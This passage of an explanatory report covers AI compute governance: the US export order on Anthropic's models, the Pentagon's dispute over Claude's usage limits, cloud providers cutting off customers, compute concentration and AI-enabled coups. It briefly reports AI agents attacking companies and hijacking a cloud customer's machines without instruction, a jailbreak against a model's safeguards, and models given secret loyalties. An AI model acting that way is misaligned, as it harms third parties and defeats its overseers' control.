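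Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a product to sell, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the work. The government has not published its evaluation. It reportedly did not plan similar controls on other developers' models with comparable abilities, which made it easier to suspect the government of singling Anthropic out.

The only formal remedy the letter offered Anthropic was to apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement, but Anthropic negotiated instead. On 18 June, some members of Congress questioned the order in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), and on 23 June a legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government. A customer in Kenya or Brazil had no procedure to use.

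On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026). Four days later he ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

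Commerce dropped the order after 18 days but kept much of its influence over developers. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

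The two sides were closer on principle than this suggests. Anthropic accepted in its statement that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter came. He wanted outside experts to assess a model before the government blocked it, and protection against arbitrary decisions. By those standards, the June order provided strong oversight but little accountability.

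### The Pentagon's dispute over limits on Claude

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had already acted against Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. It objected that Claude was too restricted for soldiers, while Commerce considered the safeguards on Fable 5 too weak against hackers.

The military, a customer of Anthropic, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

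The department began to remove Claude from its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for it. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

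Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco threw out the first designation. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two to one. It concluded that Hegseth had acted because contract talks had failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public.

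The second law concerns the risk that someone may sabotage software, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The majority replied that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority added that it had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not consider a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

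The majority's reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government use, after installation. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most software companies can do both. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk if it said it would cut off a customer who didn't pay.

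The Pentagon does have a real problem. An army cannot plan operations with a tool that might refuse halfway through because its maker disapproves, and the maker trained those refusals into the model, where the customer cannot remove them. A customer would ordinarily buy from someone else, but Hegseth made that decision for the contractors as well. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, defended this on CNBC in November by asking who is in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which is far more than the two uses that Anthropic names. Public accounts of the dispute differ on how much the company refused.

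On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and called the designation "conclusion first and justification later". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided, and the second designation remained in force.

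### Providers that cut off a customer

A provider can also refuse service without a government order. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. It gave about a day's notice, relying on a contract that lets it suspend customers who break its acceptable use rules. Parler went offline and sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach.

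Ten days after Parler sued Amazon for suspending its cloud service, Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order Amazon to restore it. She thought Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim because the contract allowed immediate suspension. Amazon's refusal kept Parler offline for about five weeks, until it returned in mid-February on another company's servers.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with other services, including protection against hackers. The Guardian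 reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

Smith said that Microsoft had checked the report against its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, without looking at the customer's content. Those records could support a suspicion, but journalists had to raise it first. The people whose calls were stored had no contract with Microsoft and no right to an answer from it. They would have had no influence on the outcome if the story had not been published.

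People who approve of one of these decisions often dislike the other, but in both cases a company used the same power to interpret its own rules and decide whether they had been broken. Amazon at least had to defend itself in court, where a judge considered competition law and the public interest as well as the contract.

### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague used Microsoft for its email. The court answers to its member states, which do not include the United States. In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person listed. Such sanctions forbid American companies from providing services to anyone listed.

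In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. They do not establish whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so under pressure from the sanctions.

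That question matters less to other foreign institutions than the fact that a decision in Washington cut off the court's chief prosecutor, Khan, from his email. He could ask the US Treasury to take him off the sanctions list, but the Treasury was carrying out the President's order. The court looked for another supplier, and in October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

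### Data stored abroad and the CLOUD Act

A foreign government may also want to read a customer's data without interrupting the service. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a long court fight over whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

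Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, so the act doesn't let them browse through foreign data centres. The act also lets a provider ask a judge to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law, but only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and the other country has a special agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do. In other cases, the provider depends on the judge's general willingness to respect foreign law.

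A US order to hand over data covers whatever data the provider controls, wherever it is stored. A hospital in Lyon therefore gains no legal protection from such an order by choosing a Microsoft-run data centre near Paris. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that no such transfer had happened so far.

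Encrypting data protects it more than choosing where to store it. If the hospital encrypts its archive and keeps the key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt it. This works for stored data, but patient records must be decrypted inside the processor before a model can process them, and there the hospital would have to rely on confidential computing.

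### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Power it removes or weakens | Power it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The provider's freedom to stop without notice or a reason | Governments that can give the provider lawful orders |
| Court review | The last word of the official or company that gave the order | The order's effects until the court rules, and orders from other countries |
| Published standards | Freedom to decide case by case what counts as dangerous | Whoever applies the standard |
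| Sovereign cloud | Foreign ownership or operation of the machines, in the stricter versions | The home government, the local operator, and foreign suppliers of chips, software and models |

How well a contract protects a customer depends on the customer's bargaining power. Parler had signed terms that favoured Amazon. A hospital with a large budget might get ninety days' notice and help in moving its data, which would protect it if the provider changed its mind. But no provider can validly promise to break the law for a customer. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it would have to obey if it lost. Suppliers can also use contracts to constrain their customers, as the Pentagon found when one insisted on its own terms. The Pentagon could retaliate with public powers that few customers have.

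Courts can demand reasons, but they were slow even when someone sued early. Anthropic waited almost seven months from Hegseth's formal determination to the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The government withdrew the export order after 18 days, a week after Legion Legaltech filed its complaint and before a judge had time to rule. A faster procedure would help, such as a hearing within days where the department would have to show a judge its evidence, privately if necessary. National security would still weigh heavily. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a normal process partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. American courts also mainly protect those who can bring a case there.

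A standard could set out in advance when a fault justifies a shutdown. Anthropic has begun to draft one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would be scored on four questions: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. A simple method might still score high on ease of use and ease of discovery, and the draft does not yet include a rule for weighing the scores against each other.

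The companies drafting the standard would be judging their own products and their competitors', and no government has to follow their scores. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Kessler told the House committee that he does not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An agency that can act by private letter has little reason to ask for rules that would bind it.

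Providers use the label "sovereign cloud" for very different products, all meant to keep a customer's computing under the law of one country or of the EU. In the weakest version, an American company stores the data in a local data centre, which doesn't protect it from the CLOUD Act. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany goes further, with a separate European company and staff who live in the EU. The European managers might refuse an American order, and European law might support them. But Amazon still owns the company, so a US judge could decide that Amazon controls the data.

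Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud software from its own data centres, so a US order to the operator would have much less force. But Bleu still depends on Microsoft for updates. If the US government stopped those updates, the service would keep running but become less secure with each flaw hackers discovered. Replacing the software with open alternatives would remove the dependence on Microsoft, and the court in The Hague has chosen to do this for its office work. It would still leave a dependence on Nvidia's accelerators.

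None of these arrangements would have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026. Lutnick sent his letter to the developer, so a European data centre offering the model would have lost it along with everyone else.

Sovereignty also gives the home government more control over customers, and not all of them will want that. A hospital in Lyon may be glad to deal only with French and European law. A newspaper investigating the French government might prefer a provider that French officials have less power over. And if a minister could order data centres to shut down, as the British amendment proposes, a locally owned cloud would be the easiest to close.

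## Who holds the world's computing power, and to whom they answer

Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep appearing in these disputes because they own so many of the machines. Estimates of their share depend on whether one counts chips, buildings or revenue. Their share also affects accountability, because few people can object to how the machines are used if the owner needs only a few to run them.

### Who owns the AI chips

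Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone held roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

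Epoch AI starts from sales of the leading AI chips and divides them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts each chip in H100s by rated speed, so a Google chip rated at 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Chips seldom reach their rated speed on real jobs, and some come closer than others.

The count for China leaves out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* mentions trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, or half a percent of the world total, so this route would hardly change the ranking. Nobody has a comparable figure for rentals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it assigns owners informally, although outside investors own part of some data centres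 and lenders hold others as security.

Chips aren't always in their owner's country. A Google cluster in Finland, for example, is American by ownership but European by location. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, puts about 75% of high-performance AI computing on American soil in 2025 and less than 5% in the European Union. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts data centres instead of computing capacity, so a small office facility has the same weight as Colossus 1. It finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

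### Who uses them

Two of the leading AI developers own almost none of the machines they use. The table lists the end-of-2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and adds the main owners of the hardware.

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100 equivalents | Likely range (90%) | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
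| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own group, partly with investors |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world total, then the total is about 20 million and the five used about 30% of it. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers and programs such as the ones that choose advertisements and videos for Google and Meta. These figures go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to December 2025.

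### The cloud market

Market researchers measure the cloud by what customers pay. Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%. A year earlier the three had 63%, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

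The small decline came from fast-growing newcomers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists SpaceX with 3% and Anthropic and CoreWeave with 2% each. But a sale by Anthropic counts towards Anthropic's share even if the model runs on Amazon's machines, so the largest owners can lose market share without losing control of any hardware.

Revenue also leaves out the computing a company runs for itself, so Meta doesn't appear in the ranking even though it is among the five largest owners of AI chips. Only about a third of the market is specific to AI, and the rest is ordinary work such as storing files and running websites.

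### Why so few companies own so much

The first reason is money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US economic output. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and owners replace them every three to six years, so a competitor has to keep raising money.

A data centre also needs electricity, and a year's delay in getting it can cost more than a doubling of its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt site in the United States that would be worth about $10 billion over twelve years. Opening a year late would cost it about $550 million, while doubling the electricity price would cost it $441 million. They estimate that a typical project takes 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 months in Germany.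 The model uses mainly public data, and the researchers trust the general pattern more than any single figure. If the pattern is right, it favours companies rich enough to build their own power plants, as SpaceX did in Southaven, or to develop sites in several countries at once.

AI chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia's designs alone account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. When chips are scarce, whoever has them decides which customers to serve first. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that large cloud companies served big firms they had invested in before smaller startups.

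Customers who have chosen a provider tend to stay. The Vanderbilt paper describes a startup that receives free AWS credits through its investors and builds its product with Amazon's own tools. Moving data in is free, but providers have charged for moving it out. At an assumed fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, moving out 500 terabytes would cost the startup $25,000. Rewriting its software for another cloud could easily cost more.

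Finally, the cloud companies own or fund many of the developers who might have challenged them. Google has its own AI laboratory, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. Part of what they invest comes back to them as rent for machines. The same company is then a developer's supplier, shareholder and competitor, so the developer can't easily oppose it.

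### Can obedient machines weaken accountability?

Two works from 2025 connect this concentration with political power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need no plotter. They expect companies and governments to replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, until the institutions no longer need people much and have less reason to serve them. Both rely on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

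1. Rulers and owners have needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse.
2. AI running on the rulers' and owners' machines could do much of this work.
3. The AI would obey whoever controls it, even where people would have refused.
4. Other checks, such as courts, elections and competitors, would not make up for the loss.
5. Therefore refusal by workers, officials or soldiers would restrain rulers and owners less than it does now.

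History supports the first premise, with exceptions. In August 1991 the heads of the army and the KGB backed a coup in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, most soldiers obeyed the order to clear the streets and killed protesters. Employee protests have also had mixed results. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested, but in 2024 it fired about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Refusal has occasionally been decisive, but it is an unreliable check.

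The second premise is a forecast. AI can't yet patrol a city, and in London people had to restore a data centre's power. But a ruler doesn't have to replace everyone. Suppose a government needs 1,000 officials to compile lists of dissidents and 300 of them refuse. If AI lets each of the remaining 700 do 50% more work, they can do the work of 1,050, and the lists still get compiled. This could happen long before AI can do an official's whole job.

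The machines also make a ruler dependent on chip makers, engineers and power companies, who could refuse to cooperate. But these are far fewer than the people the machines would replace, and some are abroad and have little leverage over the ruler. If Nvidia stopped selling to a government that had turned on its citizens, the chips already installed would keep working for years.

The third premise is the most doubtful today. OpenAI's agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack, and the Pentagon complained that Claude would not do everything it wanted. A ruler could hardly stake a coup on agents that might act on their own or refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build on this by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own bosses. But whoever controls the training can produce a version without the refusal. An insider could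 even give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the whole government while favouring one person, so Davidson and colleagues also call for outside audits. Disobedient AI is also no substitute for a conscientious official, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not acting for the public.

One objection to the fourth premise is that courts and elections still exist, and that no developer had an overwhelming lead in computing power at the end of 2025. A president who corrupted one company's model would still face four other companies' models. But all five companies are American, so one government can put pressure on all of them. Courts and elections also depend on cooperation. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and police wouldn't help him stay, so if people had less power to refuse, elections would be weaker too.

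Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that lives on taxes from wages needs its citizens to work, whereas one that lives on taxes from AI companies needs them less. Oil states offer a partial comparison. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change in revenue if they are in place first.

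The argument therefore establishes that there is a danger, not that the harm will happen. No government has yet replaced so many officials with AI that their refusal to cooperate would no longer matter. This is a reason to agree on safeguards now, while rulers still need the people who would insist on them. Davidson and colleagues propose, among other things, that governments buy AI from several suppliers and let no single person control the systems that matter most to the military.

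### Are a few owners easier to regulate?

Concentration also makes computing power easier to oversee, because a regulator has fewer companies to watch. The US government had to write to only one company for its June export order. Seferis and Fist assume, in their method for detecting secret training runs, that fewer than ten providers could host them. The order and the method would both have worked less well if ownership were spread over thousands of firms.

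But government control of computing power does not by itself ensure accountability to the people affected. The concentration of computing power let the US government act quickly in June, but it also left everyone else dependent on that government's judgement.

Large owners can also resist regulators, especially foreign ones. The European Union has fined Apple, Meta and Google under its rules for the largest technology companies. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports that these rules have angered President Trump and complicated trade talks. So a small country that wants to regulate Amazon may have to deal with the US government first. Concentrated ownership makes regulation easier mainly for governments that already have power over the owners.

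### Competition cases in Britain and the EU

In 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should have "strategic market status", a legal label that would let the CMA impose rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA decided instead to work with both companies on voluntary steps, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an article by the law firm Macfarlanes.

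On 16 October the CMA announced the first results. Amazon and Microsoft had begun to connect their data centres with those of rivals, starting with Google. They had abolished data transfer fees for customers who move to another provider and reduced them for customers who use several clouds at once. The CMA considers this progress but not enough, and has agreed with both companies to work next on credentials and permission rules. Each cloud handles these differently, so a customer who moves has to rebuild much of the system that determines who may do what.

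Microsoft read the announcement as an admission that its position in the cloud does not justify the label, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA did not go that far, since it kept open the option of a full investigation and promised another update in spring 2027. It has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. This could affect the cloud indirectly, because the CMA is examining what Microsoft charges and requires when customers run its software on a competitor's machines.

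The European Commission has moved closer to binding rules. It opened investigations in November 2025, and in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) it took the preliminary view that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. They fall short of the act's size thresholds, but the Commission regards them as an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Together they have 55% of the European cloud market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

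On 30 November 2026, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited unnamed sources who expected a final decision within weeks. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to make their services work with those of competitors, stop favouring their own products and make it easier for customers to leave. Amazon says that competition in Europe is healthy, and Microsoft objects that the Commission is ignoring Google's growth. Microsoft has a point, as Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year.

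A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch, starting in January 2027. Such measures remove real obstacles, but it is too early to see an effect on the market. The three leaders' combined share fell by about two percentage points in a year, but Synergy attributes the decline in established providers' shares to the rapid growth of newer cloud companies, not to regulators.

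Easier switching helps customers hold a provider to account by leaving. This works less well for a customer who needs 10,000 accelerators, because another provider may have none free. It also doesn't help people who aren't customers, such as the families in Southaven who live with noise from a data centre.

### Publicly owned computing

A government can also own machines, as European states do jointly through EuroHPC. China, the United States and the EU all have many public supercomputers, though most were built for science rather than for training AI models. The newer ones suit AI better but are small by commercial standards. JUPITER, the largest in Europe, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators, roughly half a percent of what Google owns.

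The European Commission wants to support much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, and received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that no gigafactory was yet under construction. By comparison, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December.

Even a small public cluster can give university researchers and regulators machines on which to test commercial models without asking the companies under test for help. It can't replace the commercial cloud at anything like the present level of spending. Public ownership also gives control of the machines to the rulers Davidson and colleagues worry about. It improves accountability only if someone other than the government in power decides who may use the machines and publishes the reasons.

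### Regulating the cloud like a utility

The Vanderbilt paper compares the cloud to electricity and water, which many countries regulate because customers can't do without them and have little choice of supplier. It proposes six measures for the United States:

- separating cloud companies from businesses that compete with their customers
- a duty to treat customers neutrally
- rules that let customers move their data and connect different clouds
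- recognising the cloud as critical infrastructure
- limits on ownership by foreign adversaries
- know-your-customer checks

Separating cloud businesses from AI development would deal with the conflict of interest most directly. If SpaceX had to choose between renting out machines and developing Grok, it would no longer have a motive to take Colossus 1 back from Anthropic for its own models. But separation would be drastic for Google, which designs its chips, data centres and models together and would probably lose some efficiency.

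The duty of neutrality is harder to judge. A power company can't cut off a newspaper because it dislikes an article, and a similar rule would protect cloud customers from arbitrary decisions. Applied strictly, it could also have prevented Microsoft from withdrawing services from an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance. Lawmakers would have to define which uses justify a refusal, which would move that decision from the company to them. These measures are only proposed legislation, so the evidence for them comes from other industries, where regulators have sometimes protected customers well and sometimes grown too close to the companies.

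### An alliance of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build and govern AI infrastructure together. They argue that the countries that host the machines will shape how people use AI, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. Under their proposal, each democracy would speed up its own permits and grid connections. The democracies would also approve one another's investments faster, strengthen weak points in the supply chain such as critical minerals, do joint safety research and agree on common standards for reporting incidents.

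Some allies need support because they have little computing power of their own. All the major AI data centres reported in Europe appear to have less computing power together than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Standards for reporting attacks would also help. Hugging Face detected the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and a shared reporting system might have put it in touch with the other company involved sooner.

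The alliance would do less to reduce concentration, because the same American companies are the most able to build quickly in Germany or Australia. Allies would host more machines but remain exposed to decisions in Washington such as the June export order. Faster permits can also weaken accountability at home if officials save time by hearing fewer objections. To limit this risk, the paper proposes reserving fast reviews for projects that meet conditions such as clean energy.

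Commercial incentives don't favour democracies as such, either. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, came first in the paper's ranking of ten countries by the value of a new data centre, ahead of the United States. The ranking does not account for the war with Iran, which could push the Emirates down to sixth if it lasted.

### What countries without large data centres can regulate

Most countries have little AI computing of their own. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every location where six large American and Chinese providers offered cloud services (*Compute North vs. Compute South*). They found locations in only 39 countries, and AI accelerators in 30 of those. South Africa was the only African country on the list. The H100, then the best chip for training, was available in just two countries, the United States and the Netherlands.

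Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with older chips suited mainly to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with no public cloud for AI "Compute Deserts". They counted locations rather than chips and left out Google's TPUs. The map has also changed since their 2023 census, in which the Emirates had no accelerators. But the reason for drawing it still holds: a government can send inspectors to a building on its own territory, while its orders about a building abroad are hard to enforce and may conflict with the other country's law.

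Suppose clinics in Kenya use a diagnostic model that runs on machines in Ireland. Because the clinics are in Kenya, the Kenyan government can require tests before any of them uses the model, forbid them to send patients' names abroad, make them liable for harm, and refuse to buy the service for public hospitals.

Kenya cannot check how much computation went into a foreign developer's AI model, read the cloud provider's records or stop the model for users elsewhere. Nor can it keep the model running if the developer withdraws it. It can demand information as a condition of sale, as the EU does, but a developer might leave Kenya rather than comply, while leaving the EU would mean losing a market of about 450 million people. Several African countries that set the same conditions together would be harder to ignore.

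Hosting machines gives a government more power, but less than one might expect. Malaysia can inspect the data centres on its territory, tax them and cut off their electricity. It cannot replace the chips inside, and since November 2026 American companies have needed a licence to send more chips there. A host with mostly older chips can influence how people use finished models, but leading developers will train the next models elsewhere.

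Countries with spare electricity have bargaining power. Because a year's delay costs a data centre more than a doubling of its power price, a government that can connect a site quickly can ask for a lot in return, such as part of the capacity for its hospitals and universities, or the right to inspect the records. It has to get these terms in writing before construction starts, while both sides are still free to refuse.

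## Computing power beyond the reach of large providers

If the Kenyan clinics downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computer, they would no longer depend on a data centre in Ireland. The developer could not withdraw the model, and the US government could not order a provider to switch it off. But no provider could see how the model was used, whether by the clinics or by people planning a cyberattack on their own machines. Private machines are one of several places where capable AI can run without a large provider.

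### Open-weight models on private machines

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Users can adapt the model to their needs but can also remove its safeguards, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Some models have few safeguards to remove. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

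Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by a matter of months in capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. On general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

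Open-weight models may be further behind than these figures show. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months might be closer to eight.

Hardware still limits what people can do with a downloaded model. A hospital or a criminal group could buy the few dozen accelerators needed to run one copy of a large model, but not a data centre to run thousands. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish publishing a model from spreading its abilities widely, because most people cannot afford the machines to run it heavily.

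### Small providers, foreign providers and stolen accounts

Someone who cannot afford to buy the machines can rent them from a small provider. Proposals to monitor the cloud mostly exempt small providers and small customers, and a customer running one copy of an open-weight model will stay far below any threshold.

Some networks have no provider in the usual sense. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes systems such as Petals and Bittensor, which can divide one request among computers owned by different people, sometimes in different countries. Each computer does only part of the work, so a rule about where a model may run is hard to apply.

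Even a large, well-organised foreign provider may be beyond the reach of investigators. It answers to its own government, which may refuse to help them or may itself be the customer.

Stolen access is different because the machines can belong to a provider that follows every rule, as when OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's machine. The thief's work appears in the provider's records under the victim's name, so the victim is most likely to discover the theft from the bill. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a model running on 24 stolen accelerators would cost the victim about $1,700 a day. A small company would soon notice that, but a large bank might not. Nobody could steal 10,000 accelerators this way for three months without the owner noticing, so theft is a more plausible way to run a model than to train a leading one.

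### Training spread over distant sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across several distant sites, whereas in decentralised training, many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator.

Large developers already practise the first kind. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to enlarge single sites first. An inspector at one site might underestimate the size of such a run, but a government can order its single owner to stop.

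Decentralised training is harder because of the amount of data participants must send each other. Each participant typically trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and from time to time they exchange and combine their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a typical home connection, a model of 671 billion parameters would need about eight days for each exchange and 5,000 years for the whole training. Exchanging results 500 times less often would still leave ten years, so participants must also compress what they send. For INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, the participants' machines worked independently for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging compressed results.

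Training is less efficient when groups of machines exchange data less often. With eight groups, about a third of the computation is effectively lost. If the trend continued to 10,000 groups, they would need roughly six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

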